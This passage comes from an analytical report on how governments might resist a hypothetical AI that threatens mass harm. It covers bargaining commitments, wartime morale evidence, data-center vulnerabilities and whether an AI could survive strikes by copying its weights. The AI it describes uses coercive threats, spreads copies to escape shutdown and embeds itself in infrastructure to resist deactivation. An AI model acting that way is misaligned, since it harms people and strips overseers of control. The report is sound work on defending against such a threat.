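Humanity could commit to never yielding, and the AI could commit to always punishing a refusal. If one side learns of the other's commitment before making its own, it has a strong reason to back down. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit first. If both commit before either knows what the other has done, catastrophe follows even though neither side wanted it. If each side independently had a 50% chance of committing blindly, the chance of catastrophe would be 25%.

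Researchers have recently started modeling how AIs might bargain with each other when they can make binding commitments in advance. In these models, an AI can commit to a rule immediately or wait to find out what the other side has done. It can also avoid finding out, to show the other side that committing first would not influence the AI's choice. A government that refused to read an AI's messages would be using the same tactic. This is dangerous because the AI could do the same, and then neither would learn that the other had committed.

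A commitment can also be conditional. People might promise to refuse every demand from an AI that, after their policy became public, bound itself to punish them, while remaining willing to talk to one that had not. An AI that knew this would have reason to check their policy before binding itself. People could also reduce the danger by choosing a commitment that would be harmful but not fatal if it clashed with the AI's, such as a commitment to a long delay. But an AI whose weapon does all its harm at once has no mild punishment to commit to.

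These ideas apply less well to governments than to AIs. The models generally assume that each side can prove it has made a commitment and will keep it. Even an AI would have trouble proving this to people. A government can show that it has passed a law, but not that it will obey the law in an emergency.

People have an advantage in timing because they can announce a policy now, before any AI has such a weapon. An AI might then decide that the weapon isn't worth acquiring. Once an AI has the weapon and has bound itself to use it, a new promise never to yield would come too late to deter it and could make a disaster more likely.

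### Making a human commitment believable

A law is the most obvious way for a government to bind itself, but legislatures can repeal laws and often include exceptions. According to the law firm Hunton, Pennsylvania's Senate approved a bill that would have banned using public money for ransoms but let the governor authorize a payment. An exception like this makes sense for a hospital that can't treat its patients, but attackers then know whom to pressure. International promises can be weaker still. In 2023, 40 members of an international group on ransomware agreed that institutions under their governments would not pay ransoms, but the agreement was not binding.

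By July 2024, the American states of North Carolina, Florida and Tennessee had restricted payments to hackers by public bodies, and North Carolina had also banned communication with them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024). A North Carolina official told The Record that the law takes the decision about paying "off the table." Government Technology reports that people who study hacking doubt such laws will reduce attacks. A ban on communication would be a bad model for dealing with an AI, because people would need to find out what it wanted and whether it really had a weapon.

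Elections make a long-term commitment to refuse harder to believe. If one government refused, the AI could wait for the next, or time its threat for the weeks before a vote. Public support for refusing would help only if it lasted once people were in danger. But elections also make concessions less valuable to the AI, since a new government could stop delivering chips that its predecessor had promised.

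Having many decision-makers can make refusal more or less believable, depending on whether all of them must agree to a concession or any one of them can make it. Suppose that five bodies each have an independent 50% chance of giving in. The chance of a concession is about 3% if all five must approve it, and about 97% if any one can concede alone. Real officials facing the same threat would not decide independently, so the true figures would be less extreme. Even so, a government could make its refusal more credible by requiring several approvals before anyone delivered chips or gave an AI legal authority. The rule would have to cover private companies too, unlike the American no-concessions doctrine, which has never stopped families and employers from paying ransoms.

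A government also has good reason to keep the right to reverse its policy. The policy might turn out to be a terrible mistake in a case nobody foresaw, such as when an AI asks for very little and would certainly attack if refused. But the easier the policy is to reverse, the less an AI will believe it.

A narrower policy would ease this conflict. If people would lose 60 by conceding and expect to lose 40 by refusing, they would want to refuse when the time came, and an AI could see that. Refusing is most likely to be the better choice when the AI demands something that would make it independent of people, such as factories that run without human workers. A promise never to grant those demands would be easier to believe than a promise never to grant any, and people could still agree to keep the servers running while they looked for the weapon.

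## Whether the public would hold out under threats of mass harm

A government that had promised to refuse an AI's most dangerous demands might still give in if frightened citizens pressed it to. Between the world wars, many military thinkers expected bombed civilians to force their leaders to make peace. This mostly did not happen in the Second World War. But an AI's weapon could kill far more people than those bombers did, and a few governments did give in to threats within hours.

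### What bombing did to morale

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) estimated that Allied bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany and left 7.5 million homeless. Germans lost faith in their leaders and in victory, but most of them kept going to work. The Survey concluded that they would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to.

The share of Japanese people who thought their country could not win rose from 2% in June 1944 to 19% in March 1945 and 68% just before the surrender. By then 64% felt personally unable to go on. Even so, the Survey thought most Japanese would have passively faced death if the Emperor had ordered them to continue. These figures come from postwar interviews, held while the interviewers' own army occupied the country, so people may have adjusted their answers.

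Police control doesn't fully explain why people kept going. Britain was a democracy, and it fought on after German bombing killed more than 44,000 of its people in 1940 and 1941. But bombing killed about seven times as many people in Germany, and the British still had some hope of winning. No democracy that Pape studied was bombed as heavily as Germany, so nobody knows whether voters would have endured that.

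Pape argues that heavy bombing makes people focus on their own safety and lose interest in politics, while light bombing makes them angry at the attacker. Bombing reduced trust in the German government only moderately. In heavily bombed towns, 48% of people said they had trusted their leaders, compared with 62% in unbombed towns. The revolutions in Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918 followed defeats at the front and mutinies, which left the rulers without loyal troops to protect them.

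### Pape's cases

Pape's statistical evidence covers 33 air campaigns between 1917 and 1991, which he divided into 40 cases because conditions changed during some of them. He rated civilians as highly vulnerable if at least 1% of the population might die despite the best precautions. He rated the target's military position as highly vulnerable if the target could not be sure of taking or holding the disputed territory even with extra effort. The table shows how often the target gave in before it was completely defeated.

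| | Military position highly vulnerable | Military position less vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians highly vulnerable | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 50% |
| Civilians less vulnerable | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 33% |
| Total | 82% | 9% | |

Military vulnerability made a large difference and civilian vulnerability a small one. Excluding the four cases that Pape counts as nuclear removes even the small difference, leaving a success rate of 33% in both rows. Coercion never succeeded in the 21 other cases where the target's military position was less vulnerable.

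Pape made these ratings himself, knowing how each case had ended, which may have made the pattern look neater than it was. Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested the same idea with a statistical model that accounted for several factors at once. Of the 53 attempts they studied from 1917 to 1999, 19 succeeded (36%), according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Their results supported Pape's main point, with military vulnerability making success more likely and civilian vulnerability having no clear effect.

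This looks bad for an AI that can only punish. However, Pape limits his conclusion to conventional bombs, which rarely kill a large share of a country's people. Even in Japan, bombing killed 0.5% of the population by the Survey's estimate (330,000 deaths) or 1.3% by Pape's (900,000). Conventional damage also builds up slowly enough for people to evacuate cities and find substitutes for what they have lost. A large nuclear attack would leave no time for this, and Pape thinks no state could withstand one.

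Coercion succeeded in all four nuclear cases on Pape's list, but they are weak evidence. Japan was already close to military defeat in 1945, and Pape rates the Soviet position in the Cuban missile crisis as equally hopeless. Downes and Glaser attribute the outcome at Suez in 1956 to American economic pressure. In Korea in 1953, China gave way over the return of prisoners of war after the two sides had agreed on most of the armistice. Stalin had also died three months earlier, which many historians think made a settlement easier. Pape left out highly ambiguous threats, and he acknowledges that this may make threats against civilians look more effective than they are.

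### Leaders who gave in quickly

On the night of March 14, 1939, Hitler told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that German troops would invade in the morning. Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, recovered, and signed away his country's independence before dawn. The Czechoslovak army offered almost no resistance.

The Netherlands held out only a few days longer. Germany invaded on May 10, 1940, and its paratroopers captured several of the bridges the Dutch had planned to blow up. On May 14 the Germans threatened to destroy Rotterdam and Utrecht, with other cities to follow, and bombed the center of Rotterdam. The Dutch government had asked Britain for help, learned that it would not be enough, and left its military commanders to decide whether to surrender. They surrendered that day, although their main forces were still intact.

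In both countries, a few people had to decide within hours and believed their armies could not stop the invasion. The public had no time to pressure them. An AI could create the same conditions by setting a short deadline, except that it would have no army.

That exception changes how much leaders lose by conceding. Suppose losing independence is a loss of 60, and an invading army has a 90% chance of taking it even if the leaders refuse. Conceding makes the loss certain, which adds only 6 to the expected loss, so C is 6. If refusing would keep independence safe, as it might against an AI that can't invade, C is the full 60. A threat worth 20 in the concession test would be enough in the first case but far too little in the second. The cases of Hácha and the Dutch commanders are therefore good evidence that frightened leaders can decide quickly, but poor evidence that they would hand over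 something the threatener couldn't take.

Japan in 1945 is harder to interpret. The Survey describes a council of six leaders who agreed that the war should end but split three to three over whether to accept unconditional surrender. They were still split after the destruction of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic attacks to bring in the Emperor, who chose to surrender. The leaders took public opinion into account but did not treat it as decisive.

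The Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November 1, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any planned invasion. That judgment is counterfactual and comes from a body whose job was to assess air power. Historians still dispute how much each pressure contributed. Pape rates both Japan's civilians and its military position as very highly vulnerable, so his data can't separate the two as causes of the surrender.

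Pape also points out that leaders resist longer when they expect defeat to destroy them. Japan's ruling families had social power that could outlast a change of government, but the Nazis had no such power. Officials would be more tempted to accept an AI's demands if they could keep their posts than if they had to give up their authority, even if the public lost just as much either way.

### What Ukrainians would risk

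In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon asked 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between strategies for the war (*At any cost*, 2024). They repeated the survey with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025 (*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, 2026).

Each person saw four pairs of strategies. The strategies differed at random in how much territory Ukraine would concede, who would govern it, how many soldiers and civilians would die, and how likely a Russian nuclear strike would be. Half of the people in the second survey saw much higher death tolls and nuclear risks, with up to 160,000 military deaths in a year and up to a 45% chance of a strike.

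When people could reject a Russian-controlled government, 76% to 77% did so, compared with 79% in 2022. The higher costs made little difference. People were about 31 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy that led to Russian control, while tripling the highest nuclear risk from 15% to 45% lowered support by only about 4 more points. People did prefer fewer deaths and less risk when both strategies led to the same political outcome.

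Respondents were more flexible about smaller concessions. When Russian control was not among the options, 65% chose to keep all of Ukraine's territory regardless of the costs, down from 72% in 2022. People more affected by the war were also less opposed to concessions.

In the concession test, someone who prefers a 45% nuclear risk under a free government to a 5% risk under a Russian-controlled one, all else equal, would accept 40 extra percentage points of risk, so their C must be more than 0.4 times their D. If D is 100, C is above 40. An AI's weapon might be ten times as bad, which would raise D to 1,000. Someone whose C was only just above 40 would then concede once q exceeded *a* by a little more than 4 percentage points.

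But Dill and colleagues think many Ukrainians aren't weighing costs in this way. A larger D makes no difference to someone who rejects foreign control whatever happens. The survey had no questions about dangers on the scale of national or human extinction, so it can't show how many people would still hold that position if they faced one. The respondents were also already at war with an enemy they knew.

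People further from the fighting seem more cautious. Wucherpfennig and colleagues surveyed Germans about sending modern weapons to Ukraine, which Russia's nuclear threats were meant to discourage. Many Germans found the threats believable, and those who did were much less willing to send weapons. But the survey's attempts to change how believable people found the threats had little effect, so some people may have opposed sending weapons for other reasons and then cited the threats to justify their view.

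Ukrainians would lose their own government by conceding, whereas for Germans, conceding would mean ending their help to another country. If an AI threatened everyone but demanded a concession from only one country, people elsewhere might urge that country to make it.

### Yielding to an AI

There seems to be no published survey on whether people would give in to an AI's threat of mass harm. Existing research is about states. For example, *Coercive Nuclear Threats Under Domestic Dissonance* (Sukin and Seitz, 2026) examines how public opinion affects the credibility of nuclear threats. Anyone applying this research to an AI has to guess which differences between states and AIs matter.

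People might resist an AI more than they would a foreign state. Pape attributes much of the resistance to bombing to nationalism, which makes rule by outsiders seem intolerable, and a machine could seem more alien than almost any other outsider. This would matter most if the AI asked for political authority, but a demand for chips, or for leaving some servers on, might not feel like foreign rule. The British experiments on automated nuclear launch don't show how people would feel about obeying an AI, because the computer in them was carrying out a Russian threat.

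Many people might also refuse at first because they didn't believe the weapon was real. Suppose 70% of the public opposes a concession, and half of those people think the AI is bluffing. If the AI proved the weapon was real and they all changed their minds, opposition would fall to 35%. A government that had relied on a poll taken before then would lose half its support just when it needed it. Pollsters would learn more by asking people what they would want if they knew the weapon was real.

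Some people would rather live under an AI's control than risk everyone's death. Pape argues that nationalism loses much of its force under a nuclear threat, because sacrificing oneself for the nation makes little sense if the nation won't survive. This reasoning might apply even more strongly to a threat against humanity. But it gives people a reason to concede only if they expect the AI to let them live.

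### Before an attack and during one

Most of the bombing evidence concerns people who were already under attack. An AI's ultimatum would come before any attack, so people would have to rely on their expectations, which can be badly wrong. During the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938, British leaders relied on an estimate that German bombing would kill 600,000 people in the first sixty days of a war, more than thirteen times the number it actually killed in 1940 and 1941.

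Fear of that kind doesn't always produce a concession. In 1938 Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to give up its border region to Germany. In 1939 the British Air Staff still expected up to 35,000 casualties a day, yet Britain and France went to war over Poland. Pape's theory wrongly predicts that they would back down. He notes that the British had become more hopeful about their air defenses and their economic strength in a long war. Germany's occupation of Prague probably mattered too, because it showed that Hitler's demands would not end with the border region.

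Once an attack had visibly begun, people would no longer doubt the threat, but they would also be angrier and would have less left to save. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how this could change the decision. D counts only the harm still to come.

| Situation | q | a | D | C | (q − a)D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack, people doubt the weapon | 0.2 | 0.05 | 100 | 30 | 15 | Refuse |
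| Before an attack, the AI has proved it | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 50 | Concede |
| Attack has begun, the AI can stop it | 0.95 | 0.35 | 100 | 50 | 60 | Concede |
| Half the harm is done, the AI can stop the rest | 0.95 | 0.35 | 50 | 50 | 30 | Refuse |
| Attack has begun, the AI can't stop it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100 | 50 | 0 | Refuse |

In the last row, conceding gains people nothing, however frightened they are. During an attack, people should therefore first ask whether the AI can still stop it or protect them from it. A panicked government could concede without asking, and an angry one could refuse even when a concession would save most of the people still at risk.

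The pressure to give in may be greatest early on. After British bombers devastated Hamburg in the summer of 1943, Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks could end the war quickly. The British went on to destroy one city after another, but the Survey found that no later raid on Germany had the same shock effect. If an AI's weapon did its harm over weeks, people who had survived the first days without giving in might likewise be harder to frighten.

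## Whether humanity could destroy the data centers an AI runs on

People who refused an AI's demand could try to destroy the hardware it runs on, or threaten to destroy it as counter-deterrence. Both plans assume that people can find the hardware and that destroying it would stop the AI. Large data centers are easy to find and damage, but destroying them might not stop the AI, because a trained model is a file and a surviving copy could run again on a tiny fraction of the world's AI chips.

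### Where the hardware is

Nobody publishes a complete list of the sites that can train or run frontier models. The closest is Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a database that covered 96 sites in late November 2026. The computers at those sites can draw 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 with cooling and other equipment. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. The table lists the five largest sites by power and gives their computing capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

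| Site | Location | Power for computers (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 | 769,000 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 473 | – |

These five have about a quarter of the power in the database. The United States has the most large sites, with 14 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. China's sites seem to be much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. In an older dataset, charted in Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, the United States has 77.6% of known capacity up to 2025 and China has 10.8%. The dataset includes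 only clusters whose location and performance are public, so it probably understates the capacity of countries that keep these details secret.

The database is far from complete. In September 2026, it covered 86 sites, which Epoch AI estimated held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Destroying all of them would have left more than half of that capacity intact.

It is also unclear which sites could train a frontier model. The largest can probably do it alone, but *Data Centers 2026* describes a growing effort to train models across several linked campuses. Several medium-sized sites might then match one very large site, although they would depend on the links between them.

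### How visible and fragile it is

A large AI data center is very hard to hide. Its chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment spreads across the roof or around the building. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's researchers count the fans in satellite images to estimate how much power a site uses, and that they also use building permits, news reports and company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that such images could help verify future agreements on AI. A few racks of chips in an ordinary office building would not stand out like this.

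The equipment that makes these sites visible also makes them vulnerable. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that an attacker can disable a site by hitting its cooling units, diesel generators or gas turbines, without touching the server halls. Fences, guards and cameras protect against intruders on the ground, but not drones.

Cutting off grid power would be less destructive but would not work everywhere. At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will have their own natural gas plants, according to *OpenAI Stargate*. Other sites have backup generators. A plan to switch off a data center therefore has to account for its fuel supply as well as its grid connection.

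A data center needs network links to serve users or work with other data centers. Cutting these links would isolate an AI there without damaging the hardware. But the AI would keep running as long as it had power, and might still act through anything it controlled inside the site.

### The 2026 strikes on Amazon

Iranian attacks in 2026 showed how exposed data centers are. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In Bahrain, a strike close to a third AWS site damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

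AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, with separate power, cooling and networks, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that rented servers, file storage and databases failed, and that three large Emirati banks, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem had disruptions.

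The usual backup arrangements failed because two zones went down at once. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, adds that some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait for repairs. Disruption was much less outside the Gulf. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, contrasts these local effects with earlier AWS software faults that caused outages around the world.

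On April 1, Iran struck an AWS facility in Bahrain again and started a fire, as News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported. A second Bahrain zone failed that month, which took the whole region offline. On April 30, AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups elsewhere and said repairs would take several months.

In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Amazon did not confirm this at the time, and BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* noted that Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was already out of service. But ICTbusiness reports that an independent conflict monitor recorded strikes on a site in Askar on July 18 and 21 and on one in Zallaq on July 24. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite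 Images Show* reports that satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg showed damage at both sites.

On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates zones. It was still working on the other two Emirates zones and promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had already resumed work in other regions. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that they did so by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

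A country with drones and missiles disabled large commercial data centers for months, even though one of the richest companies in the world was trying to repair them. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it in only one place. An AI with a copy of its weights on another continent would still have them, just as the customers with backups still had their data.

The comparison is limited because these were general cloud data centers close to Iran, while most of the largest AI sites are deep inside the United States, where they would be much harder for a foreign attacker to reach. Future sites may also be harder to destroy. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering putting data centers underground.

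The American government could stop a data center in Texas by ordering the owner to shut it down, or by sending people to disconnect the power and remove the chips. This would be cheaper and safer than bombing, and the owner could restart the site if the alarm proved false. To stop a data center abroad, the government would need the host government's consent or would have to attack. An adviser should therefore sort sites by who can switch them off, and count a site as a military target only if neither the American government nor a consenting host government can shut it down.

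### Why the AI could survive

An AI's weights take up little space compared with the data centers that run them. Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them to another data center at one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours.

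Running the model takes more equipment. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them would be just enough to hold the weights. Two standard servers of eight chips each would be enough to run the model, with some room for working memory. Most leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but even a model ten times larger would need only about 160 chips, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million.

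The world has many more chips than that. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the total for January 2026. If people destroyed 99% of that stock, the remaining 150,000 H100 equivalents could run about 9,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model at 16 chips each. If they destroyed 99.99%, the remainder could still run about 90. These figures are rough because H100 equivalents measure computing speed, not memory. The AI would also have to get control of the remaining chips before people did.

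Still, with 90 copies instead of hundreds of thousands, the AI could do far less work at once. It would also have trouble training a stronger successor, because training a large model requires many chips that constantly exchange data.

If an AI had only home computers in different cities, even running its model would be slow. Suppose it split the model across ten groups of machines, and passing data from one group to the next took a twentieth of a second. Each token (a word or piece of a word) would take half a second to pass through all ten groups, so a 1,000-token reply would take more than eight minutes. Two good servers in one room might produce the same reply in about twenty seconds. The delay would matter a lot for hacking or running a robot, but not much for sending a threat.

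Destroying most of the AI's capacity would also be much easier than destroying every copy of its weights. The table shows an illustrative attack with a 95% chance of destroying each site. It assumes that the sites are the same size, each has a copy of the weights, and the strike on each site succeeds or fails independently.

| Sites with a copy | Expected share of capacity destroyed | Chance that no copy survives |
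|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 50 | 95% | 8% |
| 96 | 95% | 0.7% |

The figures in the last column also hold only if people know about every copy. If there were a 30% chance that the attack would miss a hidden copy, the chance of eliminating the AI in the top row would fall from 60% to 42%. If the AI were an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded, the chance of eliminating it would be close to zero. An adviser who is told that a strike would be "95% effective" should ask which column the figure comes from.

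A surviving copy of the AI's weights might be less of a threat than the AI was before the attack. The weights don't include the notes, passwords and recent messages that an AI uses to carry out a plan. If those existed only at a destroyed site, a copy elsewhere might have no record of how to reach the weapon, or even that the weapon existed. But an AI that expected an attack could back up this information along with its weights, and an automatic trigger could set off the weapon without either.

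The AI considered here would still depend on people for power and repairs, which would make it harder to hide. A copy on a stolen server might last for months if the owner didn't notice it, but it couldn't openly order replacement chips. Destroying the known sites might therefore leave an AI too weak to grow but still able to carry out its threat.

### RAND's study of worldwide options

If an AI had already spread widely, people might look for a way to reach every copy at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three methods, chosen because the United States could in theory use them alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out missile strikes on power or computing sites because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

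**Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions in space can send out a pulse that damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. The damage is uncertain because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse could also cripple the power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

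People could try to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that direct traffic, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or the physical exchange points where networks connect. The directory looks the easiest to shut down, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. However, many networks keep local copies, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes. A shutdown would also interfere with banking, public safety and other essential services. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find its remaining copies without the internet.

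One kind of counter-AI would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options and would do less damage to infrastructure, but they are highly speculative. Strict limits might make a counter-AI too weak to win, but without them it might become a second rogue AI.

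The counter-AI's main advantage would be its access to whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. People would lose that advantage if they had already bombed those data centers. It would therefore make sense to secure and isolate the large sites first, and to keep some that people were confident they controlled.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world. He recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand. He adds that if people can identify the sites that matter, cutting power to a data center cluster or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

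His scenario is harsher than the one considered here in one important respect, because his AI can survive without human maintainers and the AI here can't. People might not need to delete every copy at once if they could keep the surviving copies from getting enough hardware to recover. But that would take time, and an AI with a devastating weapon might use the weapon before they finished.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

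The best-known proposal for deterrence through threats to data centers concerns rival governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

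Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to building a superintelligent AI would endanger its rivals whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it. The rivals would therefore want to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing for dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

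MAIM aims to influence the people who decide whether to continue a project. It would work the same way if the AI knew nothing about the threat, so MAIM is not evidence that an AI would give in to one. Sabotage is most useful before a model is finished. Once a government has a trained model, bombing the data center where it was trained may leave the weights intact elsewhere.

Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. A government can tell when a nuclear attack has happened, but it might not notice that a rival was close to superintelligence. Satellites can show how large a data center is, but not whether researchers have found a better way to use it. It is also unclear how much progress should trigger sabotage, and a government that feared being too late might attack too early. The rival could respond by hiding, dispersing or fortifying its data centers. Bombing a data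 center in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers, which makes the threat hard to believe.

Suppose a government would gain 100 by finishing first and lose 40 if a rival sabotaged its project. It would stop only if it thought the chance of successful sabotage was above 100/140, or about 71%. If the rival had an 80% chance of noticing in time, an 80% chance of being willing to act if it noticed, and an 80% chance of succeeding if it acted, the overall chance would be only 51%, so the government would continue.

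Supporters can reply that sabotage only has to make racing unattractive, and that a one-year delay might be enough for negotiations. The size of the projects also helps their case, because a government would have trouble hiding them. The computing capacity of the most powerful data center on record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. A finished model would be easier to hide, since it could run on a few servers.

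## Whether threatening data centers would deter an AI

People can damage an AI's data centers much more easily than they can destroy every copy of its weights. An adviser can use the concession test with the roles reversed to judge whether threatening the data centers would restrain the AI. C is now what the AI gives up by not using or exploiting its weapon, and D is what it loses if people destroy its hardware. People destroy the hardware with probability q if the AI misbehaves and with probability *a* if it behaves. An AI that weighs only expected loss holds back when (q − *a*)D is greater than C.

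The numbers below are illustrative.

| The AI's position | q | a | D | C | (q − a)D | Holds back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs its data centers and expects to keep them if it behaves | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 70 | Yes |
| Could rebuild after losing them | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 14 | No |
| Doubts that people would strike | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 20 | No |
| Expects people to shut it down anyway | 0.8 | 0.7 | 100 | 30 | 10 | No |

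### What an AI stands to lose

Shulman told Patel that the threat of mutual destruction might deter a rogue AI much less than it deters a government. Developers constantly create and destroy copies of a model during training, so the goals a model has after training probably don't include much concern for any one copy. A group of AIs might accept losing nearly all its hardware if a few copies survived with the equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. Patel compared the copies that would be destroyed to worker ants that die to protect their queen.

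Shulman acknowledged that this equipment would have to be very large with current technology, and that a smaller version would need technology the AI had not yet developed.

An AI that killed everyone without having the means to rebuild would last only until its chips wore out. According to *Extinction Attacks*, it would have to take over power generation and the grid within hours or days to last even that long. Destroying its data centers would leave it with even less hardware.

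So the AI's loss depends more on whether it can rebuild than on how many copies survive. Suppose an AI cares about how much work it can do over the next fifty years, and its present hardware does one unit of work a year. People then destroy 99% of that hardware. If the rest wears out after six years and the AI can't replace it, the AI does 0.06 units of work instead of 50. If it can restore everything after ten years, it does about 40 units and loses only a fifth of the total. The second row of the table describes the second case.

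An AI with modest goals could be harder to deter. If its only goal were to finish one calculation, a few servers might be enough, and it would lose little if humans bombed a hundred data centers.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that deterrence makes sense at all against a powerful AI outside human control, because such an AI is unlikely to share the incentives that make people avoid punishment. That seems too strong for an AI that sends ultimatums. Such an AI is already comparing what people will do under different conditions, so it can presumably understand a threat. The paper argues more convincingly that once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, people may have little left to threaten it with.

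### Whether people would carry out the threat

People could threaten to destroy the data centers if the AI used its weapon, or merely used it as leverage to get what it wanted. The AI has much more reason to believe the first threat.

Suppose the AI orders a government to let it build a power station, which would be a loss of 20 for people. Striking the data centers would mean a loss of 10 in services and a 30% chance of setting off the weapon, which would be a further loss of 100. The expected loss from a strike is 40, so people would do better to accept the power station, and the AI can work this out too.

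Once the AI has used its only weapon, a strike on its data centers can no longer trigger that weapon. Striking would also benefit the survivors by stopping the AI from rebuilding or making another weapon. The AI should expect retaliation unless its attack would leave too few people able to find and reach its hardware.

Losing AI services could do more harm as people come to rely on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off a system and still hesitate because it has no workable alternative. Banks, hospitals and armies could be in that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Hendrycks's warning that some AIs would make themselves part of power grids and financial systems so that people could not easily deactivate them.

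Even a well-behaved AI could weaken the threat, because people see little reason to maintain backups they never use. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this as natural selection. People who can manage without AI have fewer children in normal times, but only they reproduce when AI systems fail. As failures become rarer, selection favors relying on AI more strongly, and people become less able to penalize the AI. Human evolution is far too slow to matter here, but companies face a similar tradeoff when deciding whether to keep staff who can do the work without AI.

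Backup systems and trained staff would reduce people's losses from a strike. In the power station example, good backups might reduce the loss of services from 10 to 2, but the expected loss from a strike would still be 32, more than the 20 people would lose by giving in. If they could also halve the harm from the weapon, the expected loss would fall to 17, and the threat to strike would be believable even in a dispute over a power station.

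### How the standoff differs from nuclear deterrence

The AI could kill a large share of humanity, and people could destroy the machines it runs on. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position for decades, but several things that made their standoff fairly stable would be missing between an AI and humanity.

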